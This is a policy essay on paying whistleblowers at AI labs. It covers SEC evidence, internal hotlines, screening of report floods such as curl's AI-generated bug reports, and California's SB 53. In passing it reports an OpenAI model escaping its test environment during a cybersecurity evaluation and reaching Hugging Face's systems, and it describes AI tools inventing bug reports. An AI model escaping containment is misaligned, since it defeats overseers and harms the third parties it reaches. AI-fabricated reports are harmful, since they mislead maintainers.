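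Research by Ronghuo Zheng, an accounting professor at the University of Texas, suggests that oversized awards can discourage communication inside a company (McCombs School of Business, *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*). Problems may then take longer to fix, and external reporting may even fall. If Zheng is right, paying AI researchers a higher percentage than the SEC pays, as Beri and Baker suggest, could give them more reason not to tell the lab about problems.

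### How companies respond

Companies that fear losing reports to a regulator can improve their own channels. In the earlier example, 100 employees would report internally without a bounty. Suppose 20 of them now go straight to the SEC, but companies respond by setting up more independent hotlines, which attract 30 employees who used to stay silent. Companies then receive 110 internal reports, and a researcher who looked only at that total would wrongly conclude that the bounty had drawn nobody away.

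Companies could do more to address the two most common reasons employees give for not reporting internally. In an earlier survey that Iwasaki cites, 59% of American employees who had not reported internally said they expected no corrective action, and 46% said they feared retaliation.

The companies that complained most about the SEC's proposed whistleblower rules tended to have weaker internal reporting channels. *A lobbying approach to evaluating the whistleblower provisions* (Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, 2017) studied companies that had written to the SEC about the proposal or co-signed a letter. All 283 corporate respondents objected that employees would not have to report internally first.

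The researchers compared 188 of these companies with 188 others of similar size in similar industries. The results here are from the paper's 2014 version, which Wiedman (2015) sent to Ontario's securities regulator while it was considering its own programme. The researchers used each company's code of ethics to score its whistleblowing arrangements out of 18. Companies earned points for features such as allowing anonymous reports and having a hotline that reached the board's audit committee rather than management. The companies that had lobbied the SEC averaged 9.1, compared with 10.8 for the others, and their channels were also less independent of management.

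This weakens the companies' claim that the SEC was about to damage effective internal systems. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company may treat its employees differently than its code of ethics promises. Also, 156 of the 188 companies only co-signed the Association of Corporate Counsel's letter, so they may have felt less strongly about the rules than companies that wrote their own letters.

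Baloria and colleagues also examined share prices around 21 events between March 2009 and August 2011 that made the SEC's programme more or less likely. As the programme became more likely, shares in the lobbying companies did better than shares in the matched companies. The gains tended to be larger where internal channels were weak and managers were well protected from shareholders. Investors apparently expected the programme to do more good than harm. But they made that forecast before the SEC had paid any awards, and it covered every effect on shareholders, not just the effect on internal reporting.

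Stubben and Welch (2020) provide better evidence about the hotlines themselves in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, which analyses nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from a hotline provider. Companies with more internal reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits and paid smaller amounts, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. They also had fewer external reports to regulators, according to FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, which draws on an interview with Welch.

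In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch argue that a large number of internal reports shows that managers are trying to deal with problems early, and doesn't necessarily mean that the company has more of them. They compare such a company to a teenager who brings difficulties to the dinner table instead of hiding them from the family.

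These findings suggest that a company can keep more complaints inside by running a channel that people use. But a well-run company may have both a busy hotline and few lawsuits because its managers take complaints seriously. The findings also don't show that bounties cause companies to run better channels. They do show why a fall in hotline reports is hard to interpret. Employees may be going to the regulator instead, but they may also have stopped trusting the hotline or have less to report.

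A more convincing study would compare hotline records before and after a bounty began, both at companies that the bounty covered and at similar companies that it didn't. The SEC's programme is a poor subject because it began for all listed companies at once. An AI programme that first covered only the largest developers might be a better one, if the labs had recorded their internal reports beforehand. Even then the numbers would be small. The companies in Stubben and Welch's study averaged fewer than 2,000 reports each over about 15 years, on every subject from theft to harassment. A lab might receive only a handful of safety complaints through its hotline in a year, and a fall from eight to five could easily be due to chance.

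Labs would also have to decide what to count as an internal report. An evaluator who writes in a test report that a model is unsafe has told her company, but the warning won't appear in hotline records.

### Whether AI employees trust their companies' channels

A lab can lose reports to a regulator only if its employees would otherwise have reported internally. Many may not know how to do so or may not believe it is safe. The public evidence comes mostly from disputes and published policies. It shows that some employees have had good reason to distrust internal reporting, but does not give a reliable estimate of how many distrust it.

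The June 2024 open letter asking for a "right to warn" is the best-known sign of distrust. Sayidali and colleagues quote its complaint that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". A bounty paid only for legal violations would have given the signatories nothing for reporting dangers that no law forbade. AI employees may therefore take their concerns outside even with no prospect of an award. But the thirteen people who chose to sign are not a representative sample of AI employees, and some labs have since changed their policies.

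OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025). Insiders had complained that the company's nondisclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop employees from going to regulators. The article criticises the policy for giving little detail about how OpenAI will protect people who use it, and for sending complaints to the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a case. An employee with evidence that OpenAI had broken the law might understandably prefer to talk to somebody else.

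Other companies had disclosed less. Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. Alphabet and Meta did not respond when asked whether they would publish theirs. Karl Koch, the founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, said that one AI company had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about the company's internal channels. He would not name the company, so there is no response from it.

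A later dispute may have made OpenAI's employees more cautious. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either, so some may decide not to risk speaking up.

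Fear can suppress external reports too. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. An AI lab employee who distrusts the company's channel may therefore tell nobody. If a bounty persuades her to go to a regulator, the company loses no internal report.

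Some evidence suggests that AI employees would go to their companies first. Transformer's writer, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, says they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once. Almost all of them then try an official channel without success before they approach the media or legislators. This testimony is useful, but it has the same problem as the SEC's figure, because journalists seldom meet people whose companies listened to them.

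Koch wants companies to publish statistics on how often employees use internal channels and what happens to their complaints. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer wrote about its policy. Such statistics would help employees decide whether to trust a channel. They would also give researchers some of the data they need to tell whether a bounty was drawing reports away from internal channels.

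Iwasaki's survey may be a poor guide to how AI employees would behave. The manager in its scenario could complain internally at once but needed four weeks to prepare a case for the regulator, and the cars would keep polluting in the meantime. Anyone who wanted to reduce the harm therefore had a strong reason to tell the company first. An evaluator at an AI lab may already have the test results and a copy of the safety rule the lab is breaking, so she could write to a regulator the same day. She would still have a reason to tell the lab first if she expected the regulator to take weeks to understand the results.

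In the survey, people with lower incomes were more easily drawn away from internal reporting, so $200,000 may not change a well-paid AI engineer's plans. But a percentage of a large fine against a leading lab could be many times that amount, and neither the survey nor the SEC's record shows how such a sum would affect a small research team.

### When bypassing a lab does the most damage

If the danger is immediate, the company may be the only organisation that can stop it in time. A lab can halt a training run (the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns) soon after somebody with authority decides to, and it can disconnect a model that is misbehaving in a test. A regulator first has to read the tip, decide whether it is credible, work out what it means and find a legal power to act. Even then, it will probably have to ask the lab to halt the run or disconnect the model.

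Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They use it to argue that the law should protect an employee who foresees such a danger and warns the government. She should be free to give that warning, but an employee who saw the escape begin would have helped most by telling the people running the test.

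Bypassing the lab does much less harm if the lab would have ignored the report. Suppose a lab that takes an internal report seriously stops the danger after one day, while a regulator stops it 30 days after receiving a tip. An employee who first tells only the lab gives it 14 days to act before going to the regulator, so if the lab ignores her, the danger lasts 44 days. The table uses these invented figures to show how long the danger would last on average.

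| Chance that the lab acts | Lab first, then regulator | Regulator only | Both on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 days | 30 days | 3.9 days |
| 50% | 22.5 days | 30 days | 15.5 days |
| 10% | 39.7 days | 30 days | 27.1 days |

At a lab that nearly always acts on complaints, going straight to the regulator makes the danger last almost six times as long. At a lab that nearly always ignores them, it ends the danger about ten days sooner. With these figures, telling the lab first is faster than telling only the regulator if the lab has at least a one in three chance of acting. An employee has to guess that chance from what she has seen happen to other people's complaints, which is one reason disputes like the one in January matter beyond the people involved.

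Telling both on the same day is fastest in every row, but speed isn't always the most important thing. Executives who have hidden a test result may use an early warning to hide it better, and the employee may fear retaliation. In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, the whistleblower lawyer Kohn defends the SEC's decision not to require internal reports, arguing that making them can be dangerous.

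The SEC rejected a requirement that whistleblowers tell both their company and the regulator. An AI programme could instead pay a larger award to employees who report an immediate danger to the lab and the regulator on the same day. Employees afraid of their company could still report only to the regulator and receive the ordinary award.

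## How payment changes the number and quality of reports

A regulator that starts paying for reports will probably receive more of them, including more weak ones. Its staff have to spend time on a report before they can tell whether it is weak, so the regulator could receive more good evidence than before and still uncover fewer violations.

### An invented example

Suppose the staff of an AI whistleblower office have 400 working days a year to review reports, and a full review takes five days. Without a bounty, they receive 50 reports a year. Twenty are sound, meaning they describe a real and important violation in enough detail to investigate. The other 30 are false, mistaken, vague or trivial. Reviewing all 50 takes 250 days, so the staff find all 20 sound reports and have 150 days left.

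Once the office offers awards, it receives 40 sound reports and 160 weak ones. Reviewing all 200 would take 1,000 days. The staff have time to review 80 reports, and if they pick those at random, about 16 will be sound. The office therefore finds fewer violations than it did before it offered awards, even though twice as many people have come forward with real evidence.

Now suppose the staff first screen each report for half a day, which removes 75% of the weak reports and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. Screening takes 100 days and leaves 78 reports, 38 of them sound. In the remaining 300 days the staff can fully review 60 of the 78, and they find about 29 sound reports. The table adds three variations.

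| Arrangement | Reports left after screening | Full reviews the staff have time for | Sound reports found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty, no screen | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Bounty, no screen | 200 | 80 | 16 |
| Bounty, half-day screen that removes 75% of weak reports | 78 | 60 | 29 |
| The same screen, but it takes a full day | 78 | 40 | 19 or 20 |
| Half-day screen that removes only 25% of weak reports | 158 | 60 | 14 |
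| Half-day screen that removes 75%, and 500 days of staff time | 78 | 80 | 38 |

With these figures, whether the bounty helps depends on how well and how quickly the office can screen reports. A poor screen is worse than none because it takes 100 days and fails to remove most of the weak reports. A slow screen cancels the benefit of the bounty. But with a good screen and 100 extra days of staff time, the office finds nearly twice as many violations as it did without a bounty.

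The example assumes that awards double the number of sound reports. Some evidence suggests that payment brings out people who know about real wrongdoing. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) summarises a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in industries such as healthcare, where they can use the False Claims Act, and 14% in other industries. The gap may have other causes, for instance if healthcare employees see fraud more easily, but the review of experiments that Beri and Baker cite supports the same conclusion. None of these results shows how many weak reports a regulator should expect along with the sound ones.

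### Tips, awards and bars at the SEC

The SEC's programme received 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. According to the SEC, the same two people had sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips it received the year before. Excluding theirs, the number of tips rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

The SEC had 48 award winners in fiscal 2025 and received 27,000 tips, or about one winner for every 560 tips. This ratio is a poor measure of how many tips were accurate. The awards mostly reward tips from earlier years, because the SEC has to investigate, win the case and decide on the claims before it pays anyone. The ratio also compares people with tips, and one person can send thousands of tips.

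Many accurate tips never earn an award. The case may fall short of the $1 million threshold, the SEC may already have the information, or the violator may fail to pay. In fiscal 2025, the SEC approved an award for someone who had explained complicated transactions to its staff and identified key witnesses and documents. It paid nothing because it had collected no money from the violator by then.

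The number of rejected claims doesn't measure accuracy either. The SEC denied awards to 275 people that year. The common reasons it lists are that the person came forward only after the agency had asked about the matter, that the information was not original, that enforcement staff never received or used it, or that the person never submitted it to the SEC. A true tip can fail on any of these grounds. Measuring accuracy would require knowing what SEC staff concluded about each tip, which the agency's annual report does not include.

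The SEC also barred five claimants from the programme in fiscal 2025 for making frivolous award claims, not for sending bad tips. The agency publishes a notice of each case above the threshold, and people who believe their tips contributed can then claim an award. The SEC can permanently bar a person who has made three or more claims unconnected with their tips. This rule does not depend on the quality of the tips, so it would not cover someone who sent 5,000 worthless tips but never claimed an award.

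This difference has a practical reason. When a claim arrives, the case is over and SEC staff can check their files to see whether they used the claimant's tip, but they can't know whether a new tip is true. Barring people whose tips led nowhere would punish honest mistakes and good reports that staff had no time to pursue. But the existing bar does nothing to reduce the number of tips that staff have to read.

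Beri and Baker cite critics who say the SEC's team for sorting tips is severely understaffed, with only 30 to 50 people. Even 50 people working 220 days a year would have only about three hours for each of 27,000 tips if they did nothing else and had no help. An AI office would get far fewer tips, but each might take much longer, because a specialist may need days to understand a claim about a model's behaviour.

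### Why the success of false reports matters

The economist's case for tolerating false reports starts from how a company decides whether to obey the law. In the model in *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017), the company compares the consequences of obeying the law with those of breaking it. In the model, a false report that fails costs the company little, but one that succeeds makes obeying the law less worthwhile, because the company may be fined anyway.

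Suppose a lab faces a $100 million fine for skipping a required safety test. If it skips the test, there is a 50% chance that a report will lead to the fine. If it runs the test, there is a 5% chance that a false report will. Running the test therefore saves the lab $45 million on average. If the regulator becomes worse at recognising false reports, so that the 5% rises to 20%, running the test saves only $30 million. A lab that would gain $40 million by skipping the test now has a reason to skip it.

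Givati concludes from this that the regulator may need to pay more when false reports are more likely to succeed, because a larger award encourages both true and false reports, but true ones more. If the larger award raised the lab's chance of a fine to 70% without the test and 25% with it, running the test would again save the lab $45 million.

This argument has limits. According to Buccirossi and colleagues' summary of *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016), the best award rises with the risk of false reports in some circumstances and falls in others. The article also finds that paying whistleblowers is better than employing more investigators when the risk of a false report is small enough.

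Beri and Baker's argument that the number of false tips matters little relies on Givati's model, which leaves out the time staff spend checking weak reports. In the invented office, no false report succeeds, yet the unscreened bounty reduces the number of violations found from 20 to 16 because staff spend time on weak reports that they would have spent confirming sound ones. Companies then have less to fear from breaking the law. Beri and Baker do recommend generous staffing, and their argument about the number of false tips holds only if the office gets it.

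Givati also recommends larger awards when true reports are more likely to fail, because employees otherwise won't think it worth reporting. He counts overload at the agency among the reasons true reports fail. But a larger award would bring an overloaded agency more reports, and a larger share of the true ones might then fail. Such an agency would do better to spend the money on reviewers.

### Penalties for false reports

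Buccirossi and colleagues study a different remedy, punishing people who report falsely. In their model, a company decides whether to break the law, and an employee who knows what it did decides whether to accuse it. If she does, she gets the award if the company loses in court and pays a penalty if it wins.

The penalty has to deter liars without deterring honest employees, and how large it must be depends on the award and on how often the court is wrong. Suppose the award is $9 million and the court is wrong 10% of the time. An employee who accuses an innocent company has a one in ten chance of winning $9 million, worth $900,000 on average, and a nine in ten chance of paying the penalty. A $1 million penalty cancels out that gain, while an honest employee can still expect to gain about $8 million. If the court is wrong 20% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $2.25 million.

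In general terms, let *R* be the award, *f* the penalty, *p* the chance that the court convicts an innocent company and *n* the chance that it acquits a guilty one. Employees accuse only guilty companies when

*p* / (1 − *p*) ≤ *f* / *R* < (1 − *n*) / *n*.

Employees accuse every company if *f* / *R* is below this range and none if it is above. Either way, a company has less reason to obey the law.

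If the honest employee expects to lose $2 million in earnings to retaliation when the company finds out, she needs an award of more than about $2.3 million before reporting is worth the risk, even with the more accurate court and the $1 million penalty. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that serious retaliation requires larger awards, and that larger awards require tougher penalties for false reports. They argue for criminal punishment of people who fabricate reports, because few employees could pay a penalty of millions of dollars.

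They also find that changing the standard of proof is risky. A stricter standard protects innocent companies but lets more guilty ones escape, and if it is too strict, nobody reports. Only more accurate courts reduce both kinds of error. They therefore warn against bounties in countries where courts are unreliable. A new AI regulator could have a similar weakness, even in a country with excellent courts, if neither its staff nor the judges understood the technical evidence.

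In the model, the employee always knows whether the company broke the law, so any false report is a lie. Many weak reports about AI safety would probably be honest mistakes. An engineer might see that an AI model shipped without a particular test and not know that another team had run an equivalent one. A heavy penalty would do little to improve her report, since she believes it, but it might stop her from reporting at all. Buccirossi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who thinks the SEC's existing rules are enough to prevent most outright fabrication. People submit tips under penalty of perjury, and they get nothing unless the agency brings a case. Rose worries more that a large bounty could lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious.

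Employees may also have a reason to make false reports when they aren't paid for reporting. Buccirossi and colleagues describe a 2017 paper by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider in which unproductive employees make fraudulent reports because legal protection for whistleblowers delays their dismissal. The paper suggests that protection might work better if it began only after a court had ruled on the report. Buccirossi and colleagues object that the paper assumes courts rule immediately and nobody can punish a false report. They point out that real cases can take years, which would leave the employee exposed to retaliation until the ruling. But if protection does encourage false reports, some of the weak reports that critics expect from a bounty would also reach an office that offered only protection.

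### Lawyers as a screen

In a qui tam suit, the employee brings the claim through a lawyer, who usually works for a share of the recovery. The lawyer loses time and money on a weak case, and so has good reason to turn it down. This screening costs the government nothing, but it is far from complete, since by the Chamber of Commerce's figures the Justice Department declined to join most of these cases. However, the department may also decline a sound case because it is small or hard to prove.

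The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom studied more than 4,000 qui tam suits filed between 1986 and 2011 and, according to Buccirossi and colleagues, rejected the common criticism that a few professional plaintiffs would dominate such a system. He also found that specialised law firms seemed to help expose larger frauds than less experienced firms did.

An AI programme could encourage people to report through lawyers, who could also help them stay anonymous. But a lawyer who is paid a share of the award will prefer cases with large fines. If the law sets a small fine for failing to report a dangerous test result and a large one for misleading a government customer, lawyers will be more willing to take the second case, even if the first involves a greater danger. The office would still need its own staff to read reports from people no lawyer would represent.

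### Bug bounties and machine-written reports

Supporters of awards often say that false reports are not a problem. FREE Policy Briefs, a series of economic policy papers, reports only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reporting in the American programmes. The National Whistleblower Center argues that false reports are rare because an award is paid only if a prosecutor finds the information credible and uses it to win a case. This is a good reason to expect that few false reports will earn money, but a weaker reason to expect that few people will send them, as the history of one software bug bounty shows.

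A bug bounty pays outsiders who find security flaws in software. Curl is a free program for transferring data, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project began offering a bounty in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. An outside fund paid only for flaws that curl's developers had confirmed: roughly $500 for low severity, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports to date, of which 73 (15.4%) had proved to be real vulnerabilities.

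In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed this largely on people who used AI to produce reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk, includes a report that described a nonexistent function, a crash that did not happen and a debugging session that the AI had made up. Developers could spend a long time checking such a report, and it could not earn a bounty once they had. But sending it took almost no effort, so a small chance of being paid was apparently enough reason to try.

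Stenberg tried several ways to screen out these reports before he gave up on the bounty. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. He decided against charging a fee for each report because international payments would create more work and the fee might deter people who had found real flaws.

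Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the problem. It can't have been the whole explanation, though, because reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year, according to HackerOne's figures.

Reports fell substantially in February after curl stopped paying for them, but curl had also moved reporting from HackerOne to another platform, so Stenberg could not tell how much of the fall was due to ending the bounty. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty, and reports soon arrived faster than ever. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), curl was receiving them at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all involved AI, but their quality had recovered, and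 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities.

The volume kept growing, and later in the spring curl averaged more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The developers were so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg judged the break a success but said he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. About ten reports arrived each day during one week in October, according to his weekly email of 24 October 2026.

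The curl project ended its bounty around the time AI tools were rapidly improving, so its experience can't isolate the effect of payment. It does show that a project can receive a large number of reports without paying for them. When a report takes a few minutes to produce, people will send one for a very small reward, for credit, or because they want the flaw fixed. An AI whistleblower office that paid nothing could therefore face much of the same work as one that offered awards.

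Better reports did not make the work easier either. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that the difficulty is now the number of accurate ones. Each still takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Many describe an ordinary bug or a flaw that would almost never cause harm, because AI tools try combinations of settings that nobody uses. These weak reports are true but unimportant, and a reader can't dismiss them at a glance. In the hypothetical office, reports like these could extend screening from half a day to a full day, which was enough to cancel the benefit of the bounty.

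Curl's latest response, in effect since 26 October 2026, is to ask people to post reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help, and to keep only serious ones private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) says that over 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be recognised as less than high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but sees no alternative. He cannot ignore them, because if curl dismissed a real flaw, somebody else could still register it under the international system for cataloguing vulnerabilities.

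Reports also no longer have to come from individuals who decide to send them. At the end of October, curl joined a free service in which Anthropic scans open-source software for flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first result, a single automated email on 5 November that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated 44 of them low in severity and one medium. At the previous spring's rate, curl would have taken about six weeks to receive that many reports.

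### Screening reports about AI labs

An AI whistleblower office would have some advantages over curl. Anybody can download curl's code and ask an AI system to find flaws in it, but usually only insiders know whether a lab hid a test result. If the law limited awards to current and former employees and contractors, as the vehicle safety programme does, outsiders would have no financial reason to send speculative accusations. The office could check that a claimant had worked at the lab, which would also prevent people from returning under new names. Employees who wanted to stay anonymous could have a lawyer confirm their employment.

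The restriction would exclude some outsiders with useful evidence. An outside researcher might discover from public information that a lab had broken its published safety plan. Harry Markopolos, who reported Madoff's fraud, did not work for Madoff. The office could still accept outsiders' reports without paying, or pay only for evidence that its staff could verify quickly.

Awards for AI safety reports would also be much larger than curl's. A researcher with a 1% chance of a $5 million award can expect $50,000 on average, which is ten times what curl paid for a serious flaw. The risk to her career discourages weak claims more than anything curl could impose on strangers, but it matters less to people who have left the industry or whose lawyers can keep their names secret. Former employees with little to lose may therefore send more speculative reports than current employees.

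Insiders would use AI to write reports too. This could help the office if the AI produced a well-organised timeline with the relevant documents attached, but it would be less helpful if the AI turned one ambiguous message into twenty pages of confident accusations. Stenberg wants a person to explain the problem briefly in the first paragraph of a bug report, and the same approach would work here. An office could ask for half a page on what happened, which rule it broke and how the reporter knows, and then question the reporter by phone. This would help identify reporters who relied on an AI system's guesses, because they often can't answer unexpected questions that a witness usually could.

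Limiting how many reports each person can have open would deal with people who send hundreds. Curl now allows each contributor only two proposed code changes at a time, and an AI office could ask people to wait for a decision on their earlier reports before filing more, except in cases of immediate danger. At the SEC, such a limit would have removed most of the 12,000 tips that two people sent. It would have reduced the number of tips more than the staff's workload, because staff can probably dismiss a familiar sender's tips quickly.

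Curl's other measures would be harder to copy. The office could not publish minor reports without exposing employees and sometimes hazardous details. It could not close for a month, because a report might concern a model that a lab was about to release. Curl's developers can often run code to check whether a claimed flaw is real, but a regulator's staff may have no access to the model in question, so they would rely heavily on the evidence the reporter can supply.

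The harm from a screening error would also vary more than in the invented example. The half-day screen wrongly rejected two of the 40 sound reports, and the total of 29 assumes that all sound reports are equally valuable. At an AI office, one of those two might describe a dangerous model and the other a late filing. Staff should therefore consider how serious a report would be if true, as well as how likely it is to be true. A report with a 10% chance of being right about a dangerous model that the lab will release next week should come before one that is almost certainly right about the late filing. If their budget depended on the fines they collected, staff would have to resist the temptation to put the late filing first, because it would be much easier to prove.

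Beri and Baker suggest a gradual start for political reasons, but it would also let the office learn how many reports it receives and how long they take to review. The office could begin with awards for a few clearly defined violations and publish the share of reports that its staff found sound, false, mistaken, vague or trivial. It could then extend the awards to other violations once it had enough reviewers to keep up.

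## What an AI safety claim must show before it can be paid

A bounty paid from fines can reward only reports that lead to a fine, and much of what worries AI lab employees doesn't break any rule punishable by a fine. Employees make three kinds of claim in their reports, and each needs different evidence. A breach claim is that the lab broke a law or one of its own published commitments. A concealment claim is that the lab hid or misreported a test result. A danger claim is that a system is likely to cause serious harm even though the lab has broken no rule.

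### Breach claims

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) offers the clearest examples. It lets the state fine a large AI developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, does not report a critical safety incident, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own published safety framework. The fine depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

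To prove a breach, an investigator needs the text of the rule and a record of what the lab did. If a framework promises a certain test before every release, anyone can read the promise, but the lab holds the records that show whether it ran the test. An investigator with both could probably determine within weeks whether the lab broke the rule.

A claim takes longer to assess if people disagree about what the rule means. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. One critic understood OpenAI's defence to be that the framework's criteria were ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, and that the company could not prove the model lacked the autonomy that would have required extra precautions. The group could make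 this case from public documents, but an insider might have been able to show how OpenAI's staff had interpreted the criteria before anyone complained.

The claimant may also have to show that the law applies to the lab. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An engineer at another lab might need internal training records to prove that these duties applied to her employer.

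Awards for such breaches would be modest. If a programme required sanctions of more than $1 million, as the SEC's does, it would pay nothing for a single SB 53 violation, even one that drew the maximum fine. Two maximum fines would yield an award of $200,000 to $600,000. By comparison, Ganz and Koch put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported figures. Labs also write their own frameworks, and a bounty would give them one more reason to promise little, since they would then have fewer promises to break.

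### Concealment claims

For a concealment claim, an investigator has to establish what the test found, what the lab said about it, and why the two differ. A wrong figure in a published safety report is not enough, because SB 53 exempts statements the lab made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The best evidence would be the raw results, earlier drafts of the report and messages between the people who wrote it, nearly all of which the lab holds. Specialists may also need to repeat the test on a model that only the lab can supply, which could take months.

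An omission from a published document may be legal, because developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An employee who says a redaction hides a failed test can therefore tell the Attorney General which document to demand.

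Whether an employee could collect a bounty for reporting a hidden test depends partly on what the test was about. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose evaluators find that a new model, with a little manipulation by a user, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the results. Before SB 53 passed, they considered it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. SB 53 only partly resolves the doubt, because its ban covers false statements about catastrophic risk, and the damage here is far below the act's $1 billion minimum. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that attacks directed by a human don't count, whatever their scale. California could fine the company if it had also lied about following its framework. If it had told the same lie to investors, the SEC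 might bring a fraud case and pay for the tip.

### Danger claims

A claim that a model is dangerous is a prediction, so no document can settle it. An evaluator may have alarming test results, but she still has to argue from them to what the model would do outside the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, and that the field lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Specialists might be just as divided after months of further testing.

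A bounty tied to sanctions pays nothing for such a claim, however good the evidence. Yet this is what many AI employees, including the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter, most want to report.

Handing over evidence is also riskier for an employee who reports a danger than for one who reports a suspected violation of law. Test results are often trade secrets. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. An employee who sends test results to a regulator to support a claim of danger may not have that immunity.

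Prosecutors can sometimes turn a danger claim into a breach claim by applying a broad law to it. Gantt gives the example of an employee who discloses that AI models can foster emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over alleged harms that include encouraging paranoia, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An early warning about those harms might now help win a case, but the employee could not have counted on that when deciding whether to report.

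### Two thresholds for protection

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if they work on risk. (California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53.) An employee reporting a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

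The Institute for Law & AI worries that this will deter people, because the harm from a new technology is hard to estimate. As it reads the law, an employee who expects 49 deaths, just short of the minimum, has no protection, and one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents may have none either.

The "substantial and specific danger" test in the US Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no minimum number of victims. Sayidali and colleagues say that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. But the employee must reasonably believe that the employer's response to the danger is inadequate, and Bullock and Arnold think that fears of highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify. The bill's other main category, violations of law, covers only federal law, so it would not by itself protect a report that a lab had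 breached SB 53.

The table applies both tests to some invented reports.

| What the employee reports | Protected under SB 53? | Protected under the federal bill? | Could SB 53 produce a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab skipped a test that its framework requires | Yes | Only if this also breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed | Yes |
| A model could help someone kill hundreds with a chemical weapon, and the lab followed its framework | Yes, for risk staff | Yes, if the lab's response was inadequate | No |
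| The same, but the attack would probably injure or kill 30 | No | Yes, if the lab's response was inadequate | No |
| A model gives expert help with conventional explosives, and the lab followed its framework | No | Yes, if the lab's response was inadequate | No |
| Some future model might escape control | Probably not | Probably not | No |

### Why a reasonable belief is too little for an award

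SB 53 already uses more than one standard of belief. Risk staff may use a large lab's anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or breach. To win a retaliation case under the act, they need reasonable cause for that belief. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances.

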